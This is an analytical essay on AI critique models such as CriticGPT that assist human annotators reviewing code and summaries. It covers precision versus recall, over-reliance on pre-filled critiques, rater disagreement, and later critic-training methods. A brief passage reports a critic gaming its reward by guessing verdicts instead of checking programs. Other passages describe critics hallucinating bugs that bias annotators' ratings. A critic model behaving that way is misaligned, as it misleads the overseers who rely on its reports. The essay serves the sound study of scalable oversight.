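A higher modifier raises recall but lowers precision. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. McAleese and colleagues found a similar pattern across models: those that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The search lets developers adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic.

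The researchers don't know which setting to choose for collecting training data, though. The best one is whichever eventually produces the best model, and they considered it too expensive to collect ratings and train a model at every setting.

A later paper from OpenAI helps explain why there may be no single answer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that the company trained for its programming system Codex. (Trębacz had also devised CriticGPT's search.) They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

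$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save ten hours, the threshold falls to about 2.5%.

Trębacz and colleagues put precision first for the reviewer that programmers use, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automatic checks during training, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept some oversensitivity. Annotators who work with a critic fall between these cases. Their ratings feed into training, which favours recall, but they still have to check each complaint and may believe a false one.

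### CriticGPT against human reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT working alone and ChatGPT prompted for a critique each caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

When planting bugs, annotators chose ones that a critic sometimes missed and did not test them on other people, which should have made this comparison harder for the models. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on similar bugs, but ChatGPT beat the reviewers without that training. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because their reviews were short, and then because they lacked some knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example) and some bugs were difficult.

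These reviewers were experienced but not the best available, and the researchers say that some people could surely have outperformed the models. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later collected sets of solutions in which experts in fields including medicine, mathematics and coding had marked the errors. On some of these sets, experts found errors more reliably than the best models tested.

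Annotators who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 62.8% of the time on natural ones. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the second figure; the more usual 95% interval would be about 58% to 67%. On natural bugs, annotators also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's at almost the same rate, 62.7%, which is the source of the 63% in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

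CriticGPT's critiques contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than human critiques, but fewer than ChatGPT's. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT identified the real fault but also objected that the program opens files only for reading. It warned that this could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although the user hadn't asked to write to the files.

Planted and natural bugs differed in other ways that affect these results. The natural bugs came from programs that an annotator had already given a low score and identified a clear problem in. They were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to find. Because at least one person had already noticed each natural bug, they provide little evidence about the bugs that annotators usually miss.

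McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether someone had altered a program, to check that planted bugs left no obvious traces. Small models did poorly at this. The researchers also used these detectors to look for the gap that Saunders and colleagues had found in 2022, where models could detect flaws that they failed to state. They found many cases of the reverse, where the critics described bugs that the detectors missed. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such a detector was a poor measure of the model's knowledge, and left the gap to later work.

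### Critic training since 2024

Newer methods often replace the annotator's ranking with an automatic test. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a critic when another model uses its critique to rewrite a program and the new version passes its tests. On a set of difficult competition problems, one round of critique and revision raised the share of programs that passed from 7.88% to 11.76%, and three rounds raised it to 15.15%. With critiques from the same model without critic training, the share reached 8.36% after one round.

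Xi, Huang and colleagues found in *Critique-RL* (2025), using school mathematics problems, that rewarding a critic only for the repaired answer can train it badly. One version of the reward made the critic too conservative, so it left wrong answers alone. Another made it too aggressive, and its critiques led the other model to abandon correct answers. The researchers therefore train the critic first to judge whether an answer is right, and then to give useful advice.

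Rewarding the judgement alone can encourage guessing. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) rewarded a model only for correctly predicting whether a program was acceptable. Because 85% of the training programs were unacceptable, the model could do well by guessing. Its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and its accuracy on new programs never rose above 58%.

Models and simple software can now plant the errors too, as McAleese and colleagues had suggested. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used software to make 7,358 buggy programs through small changes, such as swapping a comparison or shifting a number by one. The model must either declare a program correct or give an input on which it fails, and running the program shows whether it does. Declaring any program correct earns 0.3, and a false bug report earns nothing. If a valid report earns 1, the model should report a bug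 only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right, so the size of the rewards sets the balance between recall and precision. *SPC* (2025) uses a model to plant errors in mathematical reasoning. An altered step counts as an error only if a solver that succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step never succeeds from the altered one.

These methods avoid the cost and disagreements of human ranking, but they don't reward a critic for being clear to a person. A terse comment may be enough for another model to repair a program but not enough for an annotator to tell whether the complaint is true.

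Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. Their own reviewer can search a whole repository (all of a software project's files) and run the code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when given these abilities, and dedicated training improved it further.

Recent AI reviewers still trade precision against recall on realistic code. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports a test by the system's own developers, in which it had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, depending on the underlying model. With two of those models, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a higher recall of 23–29%, but its precision was only 7–8%. These precision figures may be too low, because a comment about a real bug counts as wrong if the bug is missing from the benchmark's list.

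## Contractors reviewing code with CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help annotators, so McAleese and colleagues also tested what annotators wrote when they could see its comments. The annotators were the same experienced Python programmers who reviewed code alone, spending about fifty minutes on each program. Some wrote a critique from scratch. Others started from a form containing CriticGPT's critique, and could keep, reword or delete each comment and add their own. Different annotators then rated the critiques without knowing whether a person, the model or the two together (the "team") had written them.

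An annotator who starts with a pre-filled critique submits a critique even if they do nothing. In the 2022 experiment on summaries, annotators had to copy each suggestion themselves, so one who did nothing would have submitted nothing. A good team critique may therefore be entirely CriticGPT's work, so comparing the team with CriticGPT alone is a better way to assess the person's contribution than comparing it with an unassisted annotator.

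### Two sets of faulty programs

The researchers ran the comparison on planted and natural bugs. They kept a natural bug only if the annotator who first caught it had described it well, so in both sets the raters had a description of at least one real bug to check critiques against.

The natural set leaves out bugs that nobody had noticed, and the planted set resembles the programs CriticGPT trained on. Because these biases differ, a result that appears in both sets is more convincing than a result that appears in just one.

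But every program in both sets contained a bug, so the experiment can't show what annotators do with a pre-filled critique of a correct program, where every serious complaint is false. It also provides little evidence about annotators who see an empty critique and stop looking. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for OpenAI's later code reviewer, because programmers could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe.

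### Fuller than a person's critique, but no fuller than the model's

On both sets, the team's critiques were much more comprehensive than those of unassisted annotators, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's unedited critiques.

The paper gives these results as charts, so the figures are approximate. When several versions of CriticGPT and ChatGPT worked alone on natural bugs, raters judged roughly 45% to 70% of their critiques comprehensive. Even the best version produced critiques that weren't comprehensive about three times in ten, and experienced programmers who had the code in front of them did not noticeably reduce that share.

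Critiques written by annotators working with CriticGPT had lower rates of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, but higher rates than those written by unassisted annotators. The annotators therefore improved precision, while nearly all the gain in recall over an unassisted annotator could have come from the model.

The gap in precision between people and models looks larger than it is because raters recorded whether a critique contained at least one false or trivial complaint, and a longer critique has more chances to include one. If each comment has a 10% chance of being false, a hallucinated bug will appear in 10% of critiques with one comment and 34% of critiques with four ($1 - 0.9^4$). McAleese and colleagues say that the unassisted reviews were short, which must partly explain why fewer of them contained such complaints.

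By the same arithmetic, an annotator working with CriticGPT could cut the share of critiques with a hallucinated bug from 34% to 27% by deleting one of the four comments at random. But random deletions would also remove some true comments, making the critiques less comprehensive. Comprehensiveness fell little, if at all, so the annotators could probably tell good comments from bad ones at least some of the time.

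Contractors using CriticGPT still left in false comments that unassisted annotators would have been unlikely to write. This is a mild form of over-reliance, and OpenAI acknowledges that annotators sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing the model's hallucinations.

### How much the annotators searched for themselves

McAleese and colleagues recorded whether annotators kept, deleted or reworded CriticGPT's comments, and how often they added new ones. Annotators rarely added any. This suggests that assisted annotators mostly edited, but they may still have searched for problems and found only those CriticGPT had already listed.

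The flat comprehensiveness is stronger evidence. Suppose CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs are comprehensive 65% of the time, which is within the range on the chart, and an annotator working alone would manage 40%, which is an invented figure. If the annotator searches as hard as before and does equally well on the programs where the critic falls short, the team should reach

$$65\% + 35\% \times 40\% = 79\%$$

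An increase of 14 points ought to be visible in a chart, and the paper reports none.

There are at least two innocent explanations. The bugs that CriticGPT misses may also be hard for people to find, in which case a full search would add much less than 14 points. Annotators may also have deleted some true comments. If they made five comprehensive critiques in a hundred incomplete by deleting an important comment, and completed five others by adding one, the number of comprehensive critiques would not change. But annotators rarely added comments, so they can't have completed many critiques this way.

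The argument is weaker for planted bugs. The model versions on the same chart caught roughly 70% to 80% of them, and unassisted annotators caught far fewer. If the critic catches 80% and a person catches 25%, even a full independent search by the person would raise the total only to 85%. Disagreement among raters could easily hide that five-point gain.

A direct test would compare how often annotators with and without the pre-filled critique found the bugs that CriticGPT missed. Even the unassisted annotators may not have searched thoroughly. They spent most of an hour on a short program but wrote brief reviews, so some may have stopped after finding one convincing bug.

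### A false alarm about encryption

One published sample shows the kind of critique an editor has to work with. The user asked for two Python functions, one to encrypt a string and one to decrypt it. A participant in an earlier study of AI assistants and computer security wrote the program, and CriticGPT made two substantive comments on it.

One CriticGPT comment concerned the line that loads the encryption library, PyCryptodome, under the name `Crypto`. According to CriticGPT, the preferred name is `Cryptodome`, and using `Crypto` risks a clash with an older, insecure library. The other comment concerned the authentication tag, a short code produced during encryption that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. The program discards the tag, which CriticGPT called dangerous.

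The researchers note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The complaint about the tag is correct, because the decryption function never checks the tag and so would accept an altered message.

The complaint about the name is more likely to be the hallucination. The program uses `Crypto`, which is the right name for the ordinary PyCryptodome package. A second package uses `Cryptodome` so that programmers can install it alongside the older library. But the warning has some basis, because PyCryptodome and the older library interfere with each other if somebody installs both under the same name.

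To resolve this, an annotator has to look up how the library is distributed, which takes longer than noticing that the program discards the tag. She could then delete the comment, or reword it to say that the old library must not also be present. If she leaves it unchanged, one rater might call it a hallucinated bug and another a nitpick.

Neither comment mentions that the function stops with an error when given ordinary Python text. The user wanted to encrypt a string, but the library's cipher accepts only bytes. An annotator could discover this within seconds by trying to encrypt the word "hello", but one who only checked the two comments could spend ten minutes reading about package names and never run the program. CriticGPT did report a related fault in another participant's program for the same request, where the decryption function returned bytes instead of text, so it evidently could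 raise this kind of problem but did not do so every time.

### What the 60% figure means

OpenAI began its announcement of the study with the best-known number, that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Further down, it explained that another annotator had compared critiques by people working with CriticGPT with critiques by unassisted people, and had preferred the assisted critiques more than 60% of the time.

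News reports often repeated the 60% figure without explaining that it was a rate of preference. heise online's *CriticGPT* said that people who code with both systems "perform 60 percent better" than people who use only ChatGPT, and later called this a 60% improvement in avoiding errors. If that were true, an annotator who finds ten bugs alone would find sixteen with help. The study also didn't measure people writing code. TechRadar's *New OpenAI GPT-4 service will help spot errors in ChatGPT coding suggestions* left out the assisted person and said that CriticGPT itself outperforms unaided efforts 60% of the time. CriticGPT alone did have a similar score, but that was also a rate of preference.

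The paper gives these rates for natural bugs, with 69% confidence intervals. The 95% intervals here are conversions that assume ordinary sampling error:

| Comparison | Preferred | 69% interval | 95% interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team over unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% | 56% to 65% |
| CriticGPT alone over unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% | 58% to 67% |

A preference of 50% would mean no difference, so raters clearly favoured the team's critiques over those of unassisted people. It is harder to tell how much better the critiques were. Suppose the team's critique is plainly better on one program in five, and on the other four the critiques are so alike that raters choose at random. The team would then win 20% of comparisons outright and half of the remaining 80%, or 60% in total. A modest but widespread advantage could produce the same figure, and so could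 a liking for longer critiques.

The raters compared written critiques, and the annotators in this experiment did not choose between two programs, so these results do not establish that assisted annotators judged the programs more accurately. The researchers tested choices between programs separately, on competition problems.

CriticGPT alone also scored slightly higher than the team. The difference of 2.4 points is smaller than its standard deviation, which is about 3.3 if we treat the two results as independent, so we can't conclude that the people made the critiques worse. But these figures give no sign that raters valued the editing. A direct comparison between the team and CriticGPT would have tested this better, but the table of preference rates doesn't include one.

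### Did the team beat every setting of the model?

McAleese and colleagues report that no setting of CriticGPT's search let the model alone match the team on both comprehensiveness and avoiding false and trivial complaints. They plotted the model's results at each setting as a curve, with one measure on each axis, and the team's result lay beyond it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that as the model's critiques get longer, the share that are comprehensive rises from 50% to 57%, 63% and 67%, while the share free of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks falls from 60% to 52%, 43% and 35%. A team whose critiques are comprehensive 63% of the time and free of both 52% of the time lies beyond the model's curve, because the model can match either figure only by doing worse on the other.

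The claim is plausible because the search ranks whole critiques, while an annotator can check each comment by running the code or reading the manual and delete only those that are false. This should improve precision without much loss of recall, which fits the separate results for comprehensiveness and hallucination.

The evidence is more limited than the claim suggests. It comes from a single plot for natural bugs, in which one point represents the team of contractors and CriticGPT. The axes show how often a critique wins pairwise comparisons on comprehensiveness and on avoiding hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, and raters often disagreed about both. The measure of hallucinations and nitpicks also groups false claims about security holes with fussy remarks about variable names, although an annotator who believes a false claim may do far more damage than one who accepts a nitpick.

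The overall preferences also count somewhat against the claim. If the team's critiques were as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer false complaints, raters should have preferred them, but they did not measurably do so. Perhaps raters cared little about a few extra complaints, or could not recognise a hallucinated bug without the research that the annotator had done. The real advantage may also have been small, and with the samples available, a lead of a few points over CriticGPT in overall preference could have gone undetected.

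Even if the team did beat this critic at every setting, a better critic could close the gap. The annotators could run the program, while CriticGPT worked only from the text of the question and the code, so some of the team's advantage may have come from the tools rather than from human judgement. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, similar tools later improved GPT-5's reviews on both measures without an annotator editing the comments. The 2024 result is therefore evidence that a person could improve on that critic, but we can't tell from it whether annotators would still improve on a current one.

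### How far the raters agreed

Raters had to explain their scores in writing, and a more experienced annotator reviewed a random selection of tasks, covering a median of 14% of each annotator's work. Despite these checks, the raters often disagreed.

Contractors disagreed less about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about its comprehensiveness, nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, but the main findings about contractors working with CriticGPT are based on those last three ratings.

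Random disagreement between raters shrinks a real difference in preferences, but doesn't create one. Suppose each rater picks the better of two critiques 80% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 68% of pairs ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). If the team's critique is truly better on two programs out of three, these raters will prefer it only 60% of the time. So if the disagreement is random, the published preferences understate the benefit of CriticGPT's help.

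Raters may also disagree because their tastes differ. One may want every possible problem listed, while another wants only the bug that matters, and neither is mistaken. In that case, the 60% reflects which kind of rater is more common rather than a single "true" preference. A shared preference for long or confident critiques would be worse, because raters would agree with one another and still be wrong.

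The raters agreed least on ordinary low-rated programs, though the researchers broke ties at random, which somewhat understates agreement. These programs resemble annotators' everyday work more than either of the two test sets does, so the benefit of a pre-filled critique is hardest to measure on the kind of code where OpenAI would want to use it.

### Short programs and shared mistakes

The programs were short. The training data gives a fair idea of their size: ChatGPT's answers averaged about 310 tokens before alteration and 400 in the altered set, where 95% were under 660. That is probably a few dozen lines of Python in one file. An annotator with fifty minutes can read such a program several times and test any doubtful comment.

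Longer programs could change the results in either direction. Bugs become much harder to find without help, so a list of suspect lines should be more useful. But annotators may need to understand code in several other files to reject a false comment, and rejecting false comments was people's main contribution in this experiment. An annotator who doesn't have time to check a comment will have to trust it or delete it on instinct.

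McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases. This applies especially to pre-filled critiques, because annotators who all start from the same model's comments are likely to repeat its mistakes.

CriticGPT's published comments suggest what such a bias might look like. The researchers say that it sometimes overstates the severity of problems, and several of the sample comments are about missing error handling or remote security risks. If annotators let these comments stand and six in ten came to prefer the program with more defensive checks, the reward model would learn to score such programs about 0.4 higher. Training would then produce more programs with checks that nobody asked for. Each annotator's decision could look reasonable on its own, and another annotator using the same critique would probably not notice anything wrong.

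Tests with planted bugs can't reveal this kind of harm, because a critique may identify every planted bug and still shift the ratings in the wrong direction. Developers would have to check how the ratings affect the trained model. McAleese and colleagues observe that few long-term studies of real-world oversight track both annotators' productivity and the quality of the resulting model.

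## When annotators must pick the better answer

RLHF usually trains on choices between two answers, so a fuller list of flaws helps training only if it leads annotators to pick the better answer more often. OpenAI's annotators listed more flaws in both summaries and code when they had AI-written critiques. When the company's researchers directly tested whether critiques improved annotators' choices, they found much less evidence of a benefit.

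### Choosing between summaries

Before asking anyone to list flaws, Saunders and colleagues had annotators choose the better answer, with or without the help of critiques. They compared these choices with the verdict of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people brought annotators significantly closer to that verdict. Critiques written by the model gave small improvements that could have been due to chance. Annotators who had help made their comparisons faster.

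The result for human critiques suggests that a good enough critique can help an annotator choose better, but it may overstate the benefit. If the critique writers came from the same pool as the five judges, reading a critique would draw an annotator towards the pool's opinion even where the pool was wrong.

The result for the model's critiques is only weak evidence that they failed, because the majority verdict of five people is a rough standard. Suppose each person independently picks the better summary 70% of the time. The majority will then be right 84% of the time. If critiques raised a sixth person's accuracy from 70% to 80%, her agreement with the majority would rise only from about 63% to 70%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 770 pairs of summaries, or more than 5,000 judgements if seven people judged each pair (five to set the standard, one with critiques and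 one without).

The standard also counts some of the most valuable critiques as harmful. If all five people miss an invented quotation and a critique points it out, an annotator who changes her choice as a result is marked wrong.

### Choosing between programs

McAleese and colleagues avoided this issue by using competition programming problems, where a set of tests shows whether a program works. ChatGPT rarely solved the hard ones, so the researchers sampled many attempts until they had a passing and a failing program for the same problem. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing program without running any code. The assisted group also saw a critique of each program.

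The researchers call the results "broadly negative". Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, and critiques raised it by only a small, statistically insignificant amount.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task. If ChatGPT solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the researchers need about a hundred programs to get one that passes, but the critic gets only one attempt to explain what is wrong with the failing program. Explaining the failure may take nearly as much insight as solving the problem, and the critic usually missed the bug. The researchers did little to test whether more attempts would help. They also used an early critic, without the search added later, so the experiment is weak evidence about the finished CriticGPT and even weaker evidence about current critics.

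The contractors also worked under difficult conditions. They had to judge each complaint by reading alone, and had less than half the time for two programs that reviewers in the main experiment typically spent on one. One program in each pair was correct, so any claim that it would fail was false. This made the task harder than reviewing programs that all contain bugs, but more like RLHF, where annotators must recognise good answers as well as bad ones.

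### More flaws, same ranking

A choice between two answers depends on the difference between them, and critiques usually add complaints about both. In one sample from the 2022 experiment, about a text on programming, unassisted annotators reported no flaws in either the human's honest summary or the model's and gave both 7 out of 7. Assisted annotators reported one flaw in the human's summary and three in the model's, but still rated the two equally, at 5.

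In the sample about Mike's disappearance, the human's summary led the model's by 7 to 4 without help and trailed it by 5 to 6 with help. Nobody established which ranking was right.

The right order is clearer when one summary contains a planted flaw. One question was about Yafa, whose father was taken by soldiers, and the misleading summary said that they took her mother. Unassisted annotators rated the honest summary 6 and the misleading one 5. Assisted annotators rated the honest summary 5 and the misleading one 7, but the annotator who gave the 7 had found the planted error and called it critical, so that rating was probably a slip. In the Azerbaijan sample, the ranking was better with assistance: the misleading summary led 5 to 4 without it, and the two tied at 5 with it. Since a different person gave each rating, these cases only illustrate that the flaws annotators list can have little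 bearing on how the summaries rank.

Even without slips, finding many more flaws may only slightly improve an annotator's choice. Suppose the better answer has two flaws and the worse one has three, all equally serious. The annotator has the same chance of finding each flaw, picks the answer with fewer flaws found, and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

| | Share of flaws found | Picks the better answer |
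|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 63% |
| With critiques, no false complaints | 60% | 69% |
| With critiques, and a 30% chance of accepting a false complaint about each answer | 60% | 67% |
| With critiques, and always accepting one false complaint about the better answer | 60% | 37% |

Finding 50% more flaws improves the annotator's choices by only six points. Occasional false complaints remove only about a third of that gain, because they fall on both answers and partly cancel out. But a false complaint that always falls on the better answer makes her choices less accurate than random guessing. This could happen if, for instance, better answers tend to be longer and so give the critic more to object to.

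### A second look at "flawless" answers

One result from McAleese and colleagues seems to point to a much larger effect on annotators' judgement. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code, and had CriticGPT critique each one without the search. Whenever CriticGPT claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

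These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic flagged a problem, and the paper doesn't give the share of "flawless" answers that were flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of them, the reviewers marked down 24% of that quarter, or 6% of all "flawless" answers, which is no more than annotators marked down without critiques. If it flagged half, the figure would be 12%.

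The critic also probably picked out worse-than-average answers, which annotators would have marked down more often even without reading its critiques. *ACT as Human* (2025) suggests how large this effect can be. GPT-4o answered questions about medical images and got about 70% right. A random 30% of its answers contained 85 errors, while the same number of answers chosen by various model critics contained 149 to 170. If CriticGPT's choice of answers also doubled the share of poor ones, annotators without critiques would have marked down about 12% of the answers it chose. Reading the critique would then account for only the other 12 points. A fair test would take the answers in which the critic claimed a problem and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers.

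Such a test would show how much critiques change ratings, but not whether the new ratings are right. McAleese and colleagues describe the result as hundreds of errors successfully identified, but they had no independent check on the reviewers. Some of the lower ratings surely reflect real errors that the first annotator missed. Others may reflect false claims in the critiques that the reviewer believed, especially since CriticGPT had trained on critiques of code and most of these answers were not code. However, the reviewers did not simply defer to CriticGPT, since in about three-quarters of cases they reported no problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

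The re-check also left out the rival answers. An answer rated "flawless" had presumably beaten most of them. If developers use critiques only to re-examine the winners, they will lower the winners' ratings without finding the losers' hidden flaws, which could reverse correct choices. The method looks more useful for deciding which ratings to check again. When the researchers prioritised answers whose critiques scored highly with their reward model, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer hallucinated problems.

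### Critiques of critiques

In a 2025 study of recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues tested whether people judge better when they see critiques and also critiques of those critiques. They gave 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators, multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics and English. The questions had known answers, and most of the graduates would find them too hard.

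People answered some questions alone. For others, they saw two answers by an AI model, or the two answers and two AI critiques comparing them, or all of these and two further critiques of the critiques. They always gave their own answer, so they could reject everything they had read. The AI models were a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5, released in 2024. The table shows how often people were right:

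| | Alone | Two AI answers | Critiques added | Critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions in each cell, which means people got 159 of 256 right when shown two answers, 165 with critiques added and 164 with the further layer. Chance alone would often produce a difference of six questions.

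Critiques sometimes raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In mathematics with the smaller model, adding critiques raised average confidence from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, but people got only two more questions right out of 64.

Wen and colleagues got more encouraging results when people wrote all the answers and critiques. On easier mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83% for those comparing two answers and 91% for those who also had two critiques. But the last person in this layered method benefits from the work of four others. Across five kinds of exam question, the method did only zero to four points better than a majority vote based on independent critiques that took about the same total effort.

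The AI critiques may have given annotators little help in choosing because models of this kind struggled to find the right answer when given conflicting ones. In a separate test without people, Wen and colleagues gave two small models one right answer and one wrong one. Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer 55.5% of the time and Gemma2 9B, a Google model, 42.3%. When both answers were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B reached the right one in about 1% of attempts. A stronger critic could well do better in the same experiment.

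### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An annotator can also choose the better answer because of a false complaint. Recchia and colleagues note that most tests of scalable oversight check only whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they found the real flaw. Their FindTheFlaws datasets let researchers measure both. The team tested models as critics but did not test whether critiques help people choose.

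A model can often judge whether an answer is correct without correctly explaining why. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the flaw. Annotators also found problems with the reasoning in 323 of 648 written arguments by GPT-4 that reached the right verdict on whether a program worked.

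Experts have the same difficulty. One medical dataset consists of GPT-4's answers to exam questions, chosen so that about four in five were wrong. A clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers in the set used for testing, but recognised only 44% of the flawed ones as flawed. The clinician's account of what was wrong matched the reference description about a third of the time. (Another model judged the matches, so some true complaints may have failed to count.)

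When an annotator picks the better answer because of a false complaint about the other one, the mistake does no immediate harm in RLHF, since the reward model is trained only on the choice. But the same false complaint may count against the better answer in a later comparison.

The medical data also include an unplanned test of warning annotators about the model's accuracy. For the first 149 questions, clinicians read GPT-4's answers without knowing that the researchers had picked questions that were difficult for it. For the remaining 170, the researchers told them that it got only 20% right. The one clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who shared the questions between them, agreed with the model about 54% of the time both before and after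 the warning. The researchers did not assign the warning at random, and the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, so even the first clinician's improvement is only weak evidence that the warning helped.

Another part of FindTheFlaws would suit the missing experiment on choices. It has 191 science questions, each with a correct solution, a flawed solution and a record of where the first error occurs. Experts revised most of the flawed solutions to make them more likely to fool non-experts, even those with internet access. Researchers could ask annotators to pick the correct solution with and without critiques, then check whether they picked it for the right reason.

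### Whether better choices train better models

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a model trained on choices annotators made with critiques to one trained on choices they made without them.

Small gains in accuracy could matter a great deal for training, because a reward model learns from many choices. In the worked example above, an annotator alone picks the better answer 63% of the time, so it takes about 39 comparisons to be 95% sure that a majority will favour the better answer. At 69% accuracy it takes about 16, and at 67%, when critiques occasionally include false complaints, about 21. Saunders and colleagues observed faster comparisons, which would also help by letting developers collect more of them for the same money. But if a consistent bias pushes accuracy down to 37%, further comparisons only train the reward model more strongly to rank the worse answer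 higher.

Developers could test for bias from critiques without training a complete model. They could train two reward models, one on choices made with critiques and one on choices made without them, then compare how often each scores the better answer higher in pairs where that answer is known. This would show whether critiques had introduced a bias large enough to reverse the ranking, though it would not settle how the final model behaves.

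The closest recent work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), replaces the human annotator with a language model judge. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for correctly deciding whether another model's solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The two rewards are not directly comparable, and people may be easier or harder to convince than the judge. Still, a critic that can tell which answer is better may need much more training before it can help someone else choose.

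## Professional developers given a ready-made review

OpenAI tested critiques with its own annotators and critic models. In an independent test, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave professional developers a finished code review to start from and recorded what they kept, deleted and added. The developers reported more issues with the review than without it, but they found no more of the issues the researchers had planted. An issue here is anything a reviewer might ask a programmer to change, from a wrong result to a misleading comment in the code.

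### Twelve small programs, three conditions

The researchers used six programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game, each in a Java and a Python version. The shortest had 75 lines and the longest 528. They planted 48 issues in these twelve versions, between one and seven in each. Most issues, such as a duplicated condition or documentation that no longer matched the program, made the code harder to maintain without affecting what it did. Fewer than a third were functional bugs. They avoided bugs that crash a program, because a reviewer would notice them at once.

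The 29 developers had been programming for an average of 11.4 years, and all but one were working professionals at the time. Each was supposed to review three different programs, one in each of these conditions:

- with no help;
- with a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked through ChatGPT Plus for "a detailed code review";
- with a list of every planted issue, which the researchers wrote themselves, had ChatGPT reword, and presented as automatic.

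In the last two conditions, the comments were already in the developer's editor, and the developer could keep or change them, as with the pre-filled form in OpenAI's study. Developers could also run the program and its tests.

Because some developers dropped out, the researchers selected 72 of the 96 completed reviews, 24 for each of the three conditions, so that every program appeared equally often in each. Only 18 of the 29 developers completed all three reviews, so the comparison is partly between different people.

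| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the ready-made review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
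| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in GPT-4's average review, or 81%, but the paper also gives the average share kept as 89%. Both figures can be right. The 81% is the total kept divided by the total listed, so longer reviews count for more. The 89% is presumably the average of each review's percentage, so every review counts equally. If one developer keeps all of four issues and another keeps ten of fourteen, together they keep 14 of 18, or 78%, but their two percentages average 86%. The difference suggests that developers deleted a larger share of the issues in longer reviews. GPT-4's review of the Python stopwatch listed no issues, so there was no percentage to calculate. If the researchers counted it as entirely kept, that would also have raised the average.

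GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from them ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. Unlike CriticGPT, which outperformed OpenAI's reviewers, GPT-4 found slightly fewer planted issues than developers working alone, so those given its reviews had to find more issues themselves to do better than an unaided colleague.

### What two searches should find together

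A second reviewer who misses more than half of the issues is still useful if the first reviewer misses different ones. Suppose that a developer finds 50% of the planted issues, that GPT-4 finds 42% independently, and that the developer keeps every true comment. An issue then escapes only if both miss it, so together they should find

$$1 - (0.50 \times 0.58) = 71\%$$

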